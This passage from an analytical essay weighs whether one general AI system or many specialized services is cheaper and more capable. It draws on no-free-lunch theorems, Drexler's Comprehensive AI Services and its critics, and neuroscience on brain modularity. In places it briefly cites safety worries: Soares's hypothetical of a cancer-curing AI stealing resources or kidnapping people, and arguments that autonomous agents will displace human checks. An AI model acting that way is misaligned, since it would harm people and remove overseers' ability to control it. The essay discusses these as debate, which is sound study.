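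But suppose the cook buys oats in sacks that last three days, so that only TTT and NNN can happen. If these are equally likely, "same as yesterday" makes half a mistake on average and "always T" makes one and a half. The tie depended on treating all eight histories as equally likely, which makes each morning an independent coin toss, so the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption misguided.

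In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats the equal weighting of all possible problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it actually meets. He also warns that showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. Choosing one requires knowing something about the structure those problems do have.

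In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to identify what real datasets have in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, so data with a simple pattern have low complexity, while random data almost never do. The chance that a program can describe a random string of bits using at least 20 fewer bits than the string itself is less than 1 in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried.

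Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to unseen cases. The researchers conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can work in many fields.

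That preference is an assumption about the world, as Wolpert says of similar arguments, but it has a lot of evidence behind it. Public datasets may be a biased sample, because people mostly collect data in which they expect to find patterns. That bias is roughly right for comparing useful systems, since there is no demand for systems that predict random events such as coin tosses.

The theorems also concern learning algorithms, not finished systems. A company could use one algorithm to train a thousand separate specialized systems. Even if one type of network suits every field, it doesn't follow that one trained network should serve them all.

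### Transfer and finite resources

Whether a general system must be less skilled at each task than a narrow one depends partly on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer is positive if the system does better at the second task than it would have after training on that task alone, and negative if it does worse. For example, learning clinicians' abbreviations for billing could help a hospital's system sort patients by urgency. But a network may have too little capacity to learn all its tasks well, or training on one task can change its parameters in a way that increases errors on another.

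Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think these conflicts make specialization the better strategy. They argue that because energy is finite, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do them better than one that spreads its effort over infinitely many, which leaves almost none for each. They point to similar pressures in nature and in markets, and to AlphaFold, which they think succeeded because it concentrated on protein structures alone. They think an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

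The infinite case rules out a system that does literally everything, but human-level breadth requires only a large, finite set of tasks that overlap a great deal. A fair comparison also gives the generalist and the whole collection of specialists the same total budget. Spending that entire budget on one specialist would probably produce a system that beats the generalist at the specialist's task, but it would leave no money for the other tasks.

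Limited training resources don't by themselves favor either one general system or many specialists. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 tasks each take 100 units of training when learned separately, and 90 of those units teach things that every task needs, such as English. A thousand specialists need 100,000 units, while one system that learns the common material once needs 90 + (1,000 × 10) = 10,090. If only 10,090 units are available, the general system can learn every task, but each specialist gets about 10 units, a tenth of what it needs. If the tasks have nothing in common, both approaches need 100,000 units, and if the tasks interfere with one another, specialists do better.

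### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival. They are replying to the common expectation that a general machine is possible because humans seem to be general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that are easy to write on modern computers play far better. In their view, Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. People also can't echolocate like bats, and they don't notice most of their limitations because they rarely attempt tasks they can't do.

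In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis and Musk make the weaker claim that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. They argue that, given enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable.

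Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides are partly right, but neither point settles what to build. The drawbacks of breadth come from limited time and memory, so what a brain could learn without those limits tells us little about those drawbacks. The objection about the tiny sliver of possible problems is not very damaging either, since nearly all possible problems are as patternless as the random histories in the no-free-lunch theorem. A system that covered only the human part of that sliver could still do most of the work that people do, and calling it specialized would not make it less useful or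 less expensive.

Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it specialized internally, for example by sending each query to a dedicated part. They also accept joining specialists together if engineers design the coordination. Much of their argument is therefore against using the same machinery for every task, rather than against breadth.

### When a generalist can match every specialist

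Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result that points the other way. The theorem concerns models that predict the next token in a text. Let *W* be the true state of the world, *C* the text so far, *Y* the next token, and *X* the model's internal code for the state of the world. Some states may share a code, in which case the model can't tell them apart. The lowest average loss, or prediction error, that any model with this code can achieve is:

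***H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)**

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even given the exact state of the world. The second is the excess loss from giving the same code to states that lead to different text. It is zero only if the model gives different codes to any two states that lead to different text in its training data.

For example, suppose two equally common drugs have similar names, but only one is dangerous with a blood thinner. If a model encodes both drugs the same way, then when someone asks whether the combination is dangerous, its best prediction is 50% "yes" and 50% "no". This adds one bit of excess loss each time. If the question makes up one in 10,000 training contexts, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits.

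A generalist's excess loss is its loss above the unavoidable uncertainty, averaged over the contexts that its training covers. The excess can't be negative in any context, so if the average is zero, the excess is zero in every context, except possibly in a set of contexts with no weight in the average. A specialist trained on some of these contexts can't do better in them than the generalist, because no model with the same information can get its loss below the unavoidable uncertainty.

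The condition is extremely demanding because the generalist must have enough capacity to keep every relevant distinction and must make the best possible use of them. Dalla Riva describes the best solution but does not prove that ordinary training finds it. If developers favor simpler models, the generalist first loses the distinctions that reduce average loss least, and the drug example shows that these can matter a great deal to a particular user. The guarantee also fails if users ask about differences that never affected the training texts. Examples in a prompt cannot make a frozen model distinguish states that share a code. Further training for each task changes the code, so the theorem no longer applies directly.

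Dalla Riva checked the mathematics with small artificial problems and tiny language models, using translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In one set of calculations, the number of language groups a perfect predictor had to distinguish rose from one to five as the range of texts expanded. Breadth didn't have to reduce accuracy, but it did require a more detailed representation, and the theorem doesn't quantify the resources needed for that extra detail.

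So the theorem refutes the claim that doing many tasks inevitably means doing each worse, but not the argument of Goldfeder and colleagues, which assumes that capacity is scarce.

### The bitter lesson

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. This lesson might seem to favor general systems, and it certainly goes against Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan to enter common sense by hand.

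Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but distinguish knowledge of a domain from specialization in it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structures. But they argue the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

The distinction is sound, because a general learning method can produce a very narrow system. But AlphaFold, the main example, can't show that narrowness helps. Its designers gave it a protein-specific architecture as well as protein-specific training, so its success might be due to their knowledge of the field, its narrow focus, or both. And if data from other fields improve performance on proteins, a good use of more computing power could be to train on those data too. A fair test would compare a broad and a narrow model with the same learning method and resources.

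### What argument alone can establish

No system can be the best at every logically possible task, but nobody needs one that is. Breadth never has to reduce skill if resources are unlimited, because a composed system with the best specialist for each task is as skilled as those specialists, apart from any mistakes its switch makes in choosing between them.

Such a system would save nothing on training, and the switch might need a lot of general knowledge to recognize an unusual request. A shared model is better only if it gains more from what the tasks have in common than it loses from their conflicts. Neither the no-free-lunch theorems nor Dalla Riva's theorem shows how large the gain or the loss is for real tasks, so researchers have to measure both.

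## Whether many separate services could replace one general system

New tasks are a problem for a composed system because nobody has built specialists for them yet. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which building new specialists could itself be a job for specialists.

Many AI safety researchers at the time expected advanced AI to be a single agent that pursued long-term goals and improved itself by rewriting its own program. Drexler wanted AI to have the same range of abilities without being autonomous or a single system. His argument is mostly about safety, but it also bears on cost. If it is right, people could have everything a general system offers without paying to build one.

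### How the services would work

A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. A service can still know a great deal, because these limits apply only to what it does. Drexler thinks a translator would benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering.

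Drexler also divides development into services. Some work out what a client wants and suggest designs, while others build, test, monitor and upgrade the product. Together they can produce a service for any task that lacks one, so the collection should eventually be able to do anything a general system can.

Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space in which similar tasks are close together. Software could find the right tile by representing tasks and services as lists of numbers and looking for the closest match. Such searches were already practical on a large scale, since one algorithm could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds. If a task falls in a gap between tiles, a development service trains a new system to fill it. The first user has to wait for that training, and somebody has to pay for the data and computing.

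That payment is a fixed cost, so the many rare tasks are still a problem. For most of the tasks at Stanford, a tool would save very little, and automated development would have to build, check and maintain it for less than that.

Drexler also separates learning a task from performing it. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, but the expert could still solve them after losing the ability to form new memories. Software developers routinely separate the two when they release a fixed version of a program and train its successor elsewhere. If a thousand self-driving cars each cover 10,000 miles a year, their developer can learn from 10 million miles and send the improved software to all of them. A car learning alone would need a thousand years to drive that far. By Chollet's definition, most of the intelligence here would be in the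 development services, because they turn experience into new skills.

Some clients will want agents that plan and act, and development services can build them, but Drexler sees agents as one product among many. The tools that improve AI don't have to be agents, and an agent that drives a car doesn't need to know how to develop AI. Drexler doesn't think this makes the world safe, since anyone with good enough development services could use them to build a dangerous agent.

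### Developing a drug

One of Drexler's examples is a reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In Drexler's model, no system would ever get such a broad task. Drexler describes the parts of biomedical research without following a single drug, but a project to develop a leukemia drug might go like this:

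1. A conversational service asks the drug company what it wants. Another service turns the answers into a specification, such as a protein to block and a limit on side effects.
2. Design services propose molecules, simulate their effects and score them against the specification. They save useful designs in a library for later projects.
3. Several services propose competing research plans, and others look for flaws in them. Managers decide which plans to fund.
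4. Laboratory services run the experiments, and a writing service reports the results.
5. If no existing service can predict whether the molecule will damage the heart, development services build one, which other drug projects can then use.
6. Regulators, physicians and patients decide whether to go ahead with human trials. Other services help them by predicting which consequences people would object to.
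7. Developers collect results from hospitals and use them to upgrade the services.

The handoffs may be harder than this list suggests. Suppose the side-effects service labels a molecule unsafe because it harms the kidneys. Patients with a fatal leukemia might accept that risk, but a planning service that receives only the word "unsafe" can't allow for that possibility. Lenat and Feigenbaum's scheduling program had the same problem with the drilled milling machine. The services could exchange more detail, but then each would need more information about the others' work and would become less narrow.

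### Training everything together

Older speech recognizers had separate parts for identifying sounds, matching them to words and checking the grammar. With end-to-end training, one network learns to turn a recording directly into text. Rohin Shah argues that this approach tends to beat structured ones wherever it is possible, as it did in computer vision and language processing. He thinks separate services would probably come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but that a single system would do most tasks better once someone could build it.

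Drexler replies that end-to-end training works when there is one clear goal. It is hard to see what objective could train a single system to drive, hold a witty conversation and do AI research. Drexler also thinks a component used in many settings will learn things that a system trained for one application would miss. For example, children rarely chase balls in front of any particular car, but they often chase them in playgrounds.

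Language models have largely resolved the question about objectives. They learn skills useful in thousands of tasks from a single objective, predicting the next token, though developers add other kinds of training afterward. The playground argument is a good argument for broad training data, but a general model can learn from playgrounds too.

Drexler's best evidence for dividing labor is a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few experts. The experts came to specialize in different features of language without anyone assigning them roles, which suggests that specialization is efficient. But they learned together as parts of one system, so the example doesn't show that separately built services would work as well.

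Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. A commenter on Rohin Shah's summary suggested that a translator, a text classifier and an auto-correct tool could all use one language service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared service to become harder for people to understand as it adapted to its users. In emails quoted in the same discussion, Drexler said that a single system only seems simpler because it hides its mechanisms. That is a fair warning to anyone who has to inspect the system, but it matters less for the cost of building one, because training can produce complicated mechanisms that no engineer has to design.

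### Tasks that don't divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that all complex tasks can be divided into separate services. Ngo's example is writing the critique, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revising it along the way and drawing on broad background knowledge. It isn't clear how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays.

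Ngo accepts systems with parts but objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does, because the best way to divide a system may be one that nobody would think of. If Drexler drops that requirement, the word "service" loses much of its meaning, since each lobe of the human brain could count as a service.

Even if tasks can be divided among separate services, Ngo expects services that need the same abilities to merge. People use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do, so economies of scope may make it cheaper to build those faculties once, in a system that can also pick up new tasks quickly.

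Drexler argues that many kinds of specialized knowledge have little to do with each other. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately, and a chemical company gains little by having the same person do all three. When services need a common ability, such as vision or language, they can all use one component without merging into a single system.

How well this answer works depends on how much the tasks have in common. In the earlier invented example, a shared component would do nine tenths of each service's learning. Drexler could still describe the result as many services, but most of the money would go into one broad system. The chemistry and finance example is also about people, who have only a few decades to learn and can't copy their knowledge to one another. A model that already knows chemistry can learn finance without giving up chemistry, unless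 it runs short of capacity.

### Where the general intelligence would be

In 2022 Soares argued that if AI is split into services, either the services lack the most important part of intelligence and can't do the work that matters, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back all the dangers that Drexler hoped to avoid.

In the drug project, that service might be the one that coordinates the others. Ngo thinks a coordinating service would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and enough time to carry out long plans. The development services are another candidate, because they have to understand almost any task well enough to build a tool for it.

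Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well. He argues that managing a chemical plant takes only some of the knowledge that its chemists and accountants have. But his model also allows individual services to be knowledgeable and intelligent. A planning service could have vast knowledge and still stop after producing a plan, just as the translator stops after producing a translation.

That reply may work for safety, but it is much weaker on cost. If the coordinator needs human-level breadth, somebody has to pay to build a general system. The other services are then worth having only if they do their tasks more cheaply or better than the coordinator could, which leads to the same mixture of specialists and a general system as in the break-even example. CAIS avoids the cost of a general system only if narrow services can also do the coordinating.

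### Human checks and autonomy

CAIS depends on people to break large goals into smaller ones and check that the smaller ones are acceptable. Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes Peter McCluskey's estimate that such checks might delay a cancer cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months". McCluskey hadn't thought of a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent instead, but he found the cancer example uncomfortably close.

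How much a delay matters depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Checking 20 subtasks one after another, at three days each, would add 60 days. That is under 2% of a ten-year drug project, and regulators would make an agent wait for approval too. But if AI cut the rest of the work to one year, the same checks would add 16%. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, removing the checks would therefore save a larger share of the total time.

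Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in AI research. They can take part in the work, guide it by setting objectives, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Taking part may slow the work down, but guidance and monitoring don't have to hold up each step. For strategic decisions, Drexler thinks that quality matters more than speed, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could offer people a choice of excellent options. In missile defense and high-frequency trading, however, a person can't react in time.

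Ngo also expects competition to push people out of strategic decisions. If one AI system gives advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. Shareholders might then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximizing the company's value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler nevertheless predicts in his report that senior decision-makers will keep their authority, partly because they will want to. They seem more likely to keep it in a government than in a small firm with aggressive competitors.

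In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues more generally that agents, which act, will outperform systems that only advise. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, which matters if a chance to make money on a stock lasts a few microseconds. It can also learn more efficiently, because it can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

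Gwern's argument is for autonomy rather than breadth, and it applies to a narrow trading program as much as to a general system. If the argument is right, buyers will want both autonomous specialists and autonomous generalists. Autonomy might still increase the demand for breadth indirectly, because when people stop passing work from one narrow tool to the next, something else has to understand both tools well enough to do it.

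Dividing a system into services doesn't keep its autonomy low either. In the discussion of Rohin Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans, and giving both access to the internet. Shah replied that people could at least read the plans first, which they couldn't do with an agent whose planning was hidden inside one network. Separate services would make plans easier to check, but people would still have to check them.

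### The economics of firms

Hanson sees the dispute over CAIS as a question of how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency people would lose by dividing a large group of tasks among several services. Drexler thinks most of the lumps are small, while the critics think some are very large. Hanson compares the expectation that AI will become a few enormous systems with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's prediction that capitalism would produce a few enormous firms.

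Economists study a similar problem, called "make or buy", in which a company chooses between making a part itself and buying it from another firm. Making the part tends to be better if this needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to grow without limit.

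A drug company can easily buy a standard toxicity test, for example, because the contract can state the test, the price and the deadline. A contract for deciding which diseases to work on is much harder to write, because the answer depends on everything else the company knows and plans. If Hanson's comparison holds, AI tasks with clear inputs and outputs will go to separate services, while tasks that depend heavily on one another, like those in Ngo's essay, will stay together.

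Hanson thinks critics of CAIS are too quick to assume that the history of business and software no longer applies. People have often overestimated how easy it is to run a huge firm or write a large program without much internal structure. Machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but they still have a lot, and Hanson expects systems with a much wider scope to need more. He also notes that some tech firms are large for reasons that have little to do with efficient production, such as patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them.

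The comparison with firms helps predict which tasks belong together, but is less useful for predicting how large an AI system will get. Firms are limited in size partly because managers have limited attention and employees have interests of their own. Adding a task to a model doesn't require another layer of managers, and every copy of the model gets the new skill. The boundaries of firms and systems also differ. Meta runs hundreds of separate prediction models inside one company, while OpenAI sells access to the same general models to many competing healthcare companies. An economy of small firms could therefore depend on a few very broad models.

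### Networks of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general ability might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. To write a financial report, for example, a coordinating agent could have one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them with code. Tomašev and colleagues expect a market for cheaper agents because the most capable model is too expensive for many tasks.

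Unlike Drexler's services, the parts of this network are agents, and general ability could emerge from many separate decisions to connect one agent to another, without any company setting out to build AGI. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to study groups of agents as well as individual systems. They also propose controlled markets in which agents' transactions are recorded and their reputations affect who deals with them. Their argument shows that this possibility deserves preparation, but not that such a network would be cheaper or more capable than a single general system. That depends partly on how many errors the agents make when they pass work to one another.

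Language models have already changed what counts as a service. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) still agreed with much of Drexler's model but thought that Drexler had neglected foundation models. Barnett had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. That reading is a little unfair, because Drexler did suggest adapting existing networks to similar tasks, but he gave no hint that so many services would start from the same few models.

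Drexler (2023) responded to the arrival of language models in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* by saying he meant the services model to add to concerns about agents, not replace them. He still described general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have.

Today's tool-using general models fit parts of both views. Developers train one broad model for many tasks, as Rohin Shah and Ngo expected, but the model calls on separate tools to search, calculate or run code, which is closer to Drexler's picture. Most learning also still happens at the developer, between releases. In the leukemia project, a general model could talk to the company, plan the research, write the reports and use AlphaFold to predict the shape of a protein. As coordinator, the general model would be the most general part of the system, as Soares's argument implies. On cost, this favors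 the critics, because the services supplement an expensive general model rather than replace it.

A network of agents may also contain fewer different systems than it appears to, since its researcher, programmer and critic may all be copies of one general model with different instructions. To replace that model, narrow models would have to coordinate the work as well as fill each role.

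## What brains and evolution show

The human brain is still the only undisputed example of human-level breadth, so both sides of the debate appeal to it. If the brain is a loose collection of specialized parts, engineers might get the same breadth by connecting narrow programs, but if it is a single general learner, they may have to build one too.

### Many tools or one learner

Hanson thinks a brain is smart because it has many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and uses many of them for each task. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that most of the value of tools in industry, schools or whole nations comes from a large number of specific ones, and expected the same of intelligence. Hanson suspects that people expect a simpler explanation because they think of intelligence as something academic. They assume that about five things in the mathematician John von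 Neumann's brain were better than usual, when it could have been 100,000.

A simple core of intelligence would be more likely if one big change in the brain had separated humans from chimpanzees. Hanson, relying on other researchers' work, thinks the changes were modest. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching each other, copying what they saw, and controlling their hands and voices. Once these abilities passed a threshold, skills could accumulate from one generation to the next. On his view, a person who had inherited none of that culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. If this is right, much of the breadth of human ability comes from what people have taught each other, and language models have learned from a written record of it.

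Hanson also said that examples of one big innovation greatly improving a system could change this view. Language models are arguably such an example, since the same kind of network, trained to predict text, now does work that used to need many separate programs. But they also depended on a long series of smaller improvements in chips, data and training.

Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind made of "agents", each too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates others that choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires still simpler agents to find it, grasp it and put it down. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of these agents and the ways they work together, not from any single principle.

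Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also rejects a single principle, but describes a "supersystem" whose parts depend on each other much more than the tools in a toolbox do. Many of these parts are specialized for jobs inside the mind, not for tasks in the world. Similarly, the heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body rather than performing a task such as chasing prey, and an animal would die without it.

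A company can buy the tools in a toolbox one at a time and get some use from each. If Yudkowsky is right that a mind is a supersystem, some of its parts are useless without the others, and a developer would have to pay for most of them before any worked.

The opposing view is that evolution supplies a general way of learning and experience produces most of the specialized parts. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that the genome is too small to specify the brain's detailed wiring, so genes can lay out only large regions and the rules for growing them. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections, more than 30,000 for each of the genome's about 3 billion letters. *Response to Blake Richards* estimates that well over 90% of the brain's volume runs learning algorithms, while genes more or less fix the workings of the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus.

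However, the same specialized areas turn up in nearly the same places in everyone's brain. Each area may have evolved for its job, or the same kinds of signals may reach the same places in every brain. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the signals an area receives.

### Rewired ferrets and deaf cats

In the best-known test, researchers redirected nerve fibers from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. When the ferrets grew up, cells there responded to lines at particular angles and formed a map like the one in visual cortex. In a follow-up experiment, ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could recognize light using mostly the rewired pathway, and they lost much of that ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex.

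Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think people have read too much into these results. Detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't require the new map of angles, and auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits to begin with. It is unclear whether the experiment would have worked in the frontal lobes. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that the rewired ferrets also saw less well than normal ones.

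Blindness and deafness are more natural tests. When people blind from birth read braille, areas that normally serve vision become active. Makin and Krakauer reply that most of this activity is in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas also tend to keep their usual functions. For example, one that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people becomes active when blind people recognize a hand by touch. When surgeons remove cataracts from children born with them, some as old as 12, the children can see something immediately, which would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex.

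In one study, deaf cats were better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled a brain area that normally locates sounds, temporarily shutting it down, the deaf cats lost this advantage. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive, made no significant difference to their vision. In deaf cats, the area that normally locates sounds seems to locate objects by sight instead.

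Makin and Krakauer conclude that no part of the cortex can take on just any function, even early in life. Their evidence is strong against the idea that the cortex starts as a blank slate. It conflicts less with a weaker version of the general-learner view, because an area that can locate things by either sight or sound is doing something fairly general. Perhaps evolution gives many regions similar learning machinery but different starting points and connections. The cortex would then be more like a set of adapted general models than a set of separately engineered programs.

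### Regions that help with many tasks

Brain injuries can show whether two abilities depend on the same parts of the brain. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) used brain scans to map the language system and the multiple-demand system, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. They then measured the damage to each system in 80 patients. Damage to the multiple-demand system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language system did not. The reverse was true for verbal fluency.

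Some researchers doubt that reasoning and language are so separate. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people with very severe language loss also reason less well, and suggests that other researchers have mostly studied milder cases. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with extensive damage to the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, yet the study concludes that people don't need the network to understand events presented without words. But both could still match words to pictures, so they may not have had the kind of language loss that most affects reasoning.

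The location of the reasoning system is also uncertain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a standard test of reasoning with patterns. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right. This leaves the role of the parietal lobes in doubt.

Scans of healthy people give a more detailed map. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) studied 449 people doing three demanding tasks: keeping track of a sequence of pictures, working out how shapes and textures were related, and doing mental arithmetic. Of the 180 areas in each half of the cortex, 10 formed a strongly connected core that was active in all three tasks, and another 17 around it were also active, but less so. Assem and colleagues suggest these areas select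 the pieces of a mental task and put them together. The same system seems to serve both vision and hearing, since *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* found almost identical activity when visual tasks became harder and when listening tasks did.

*Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* raises the possibility that a region that is active in every task may contain separate, specialized groups of cells. The multiple-demand system also doesn't explain everything about organized behavior. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, describe earlier work in which patients' loss of fluid intelligence did not predict their trouble with a realistic everyday task.

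Still, the brain seems to combine specialized parts with machinery that helps coordinate almost any difficult task. This fits Soares's argument that a collection of AI services would need general intelligence somewhere. Anyone hoping to reach human-level breadth with narrow programs alone can't cite the brain as a precedent.

### Why people's test scores go together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They can summarize it with a single number for each person, the general factor or *g*, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence-test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who discovered the pattern, thought one underlying ability caused it.

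Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* calls the sampling model. Each test draws on many basic processes, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 processes, which are equally important and vary independently from person to person. If each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests will share 25 on average, so:

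**typical correlation = shared processes ÷ processes per test = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5**

The scores go together even though there is no general ability in the example.

In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021) looked for such overlaps by scanning 60 adults while they took 12 tests. More than half of the brain locations that became active were active in at least nine of the tests. Even so, a computer could use the pattern of brain activity and connections to identify which test someone was taking 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% by guessing. Pairs of tests that used more similar areas also had more closely related scores in earlier data from over 60,000 people. These findings fit the sampling model well, but they don't rule out an additional cause that affects every test, such as the general quality of a person's brain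 cells.

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a single general ability did. This looks like positive transfer, which would favor learning many tasks in one system. But the study covered only two abilities, and the researchers did not train one to see whether the other improved.

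Whatever its cause, the positive manifold describes differences between people, not the parts of a mind. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes and headlights than cheap ones, even though brakes and headlights are separate mechanisms. So *g* is weak evidence that intelligence is one thing, and its absence would not have shown that it is many things.

### Why evolution produces modules

In 1962 Herbert Simon, who had helped build the General Problem Solver, argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable. The components of each part interact mostly with each other and only weakly with other parts, so over short periods each part behaves almost independently. In a hospital, for example, the radiology staff work with each other all day but send other departments only a few reports.

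Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. If Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per finished watch and Hora needs about 1,200. Simon thought that complex organisms would likewise evolve much faster if they had stable parts.

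Natural selection can't favor a design because it will be useful later. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a more immediate possible cause of modularity, selection for fewer and shorter connections. Nerve fibers take material to grow and energy to maintain and use, and long ones delay signals.

The researchers simulated the evolution of small networks with eight inputs, like an eye with eight pixels. Each network had to report whether there was an object on both the left and right sides. In 50 runs, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In another 50, networks with shorter connections also had an advantage. After 25,000 generations, 56% of the runs that favored short connections had produced separate modules for left and right, and none of the accuracy-only runs had. The typical network was perfectly accurate in the runs that favored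 short connections and scored 98% in the accuracy-only runs. When the task changed to reporting an object on *either* side, networks from the runs that favored short connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks from the accuracy-only runs.

The task suited modules because a network could check each side separately. Networks became less modular when the task required information from all eight inputs together, though a connection cost still had some effect. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that connection costs also produce modules within modules, and that this nested structure did not evolve without the costs, even when the task had the same structure.

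The brain's modules may therefore exist partly to save wiring. If so, they are weaker evidence about whether dividing an AI system would make it smarter. The faster adaptation is more relevant to engineers, who often need to change one part of a product without breaking the rest.

### Whether general intelligence lasts

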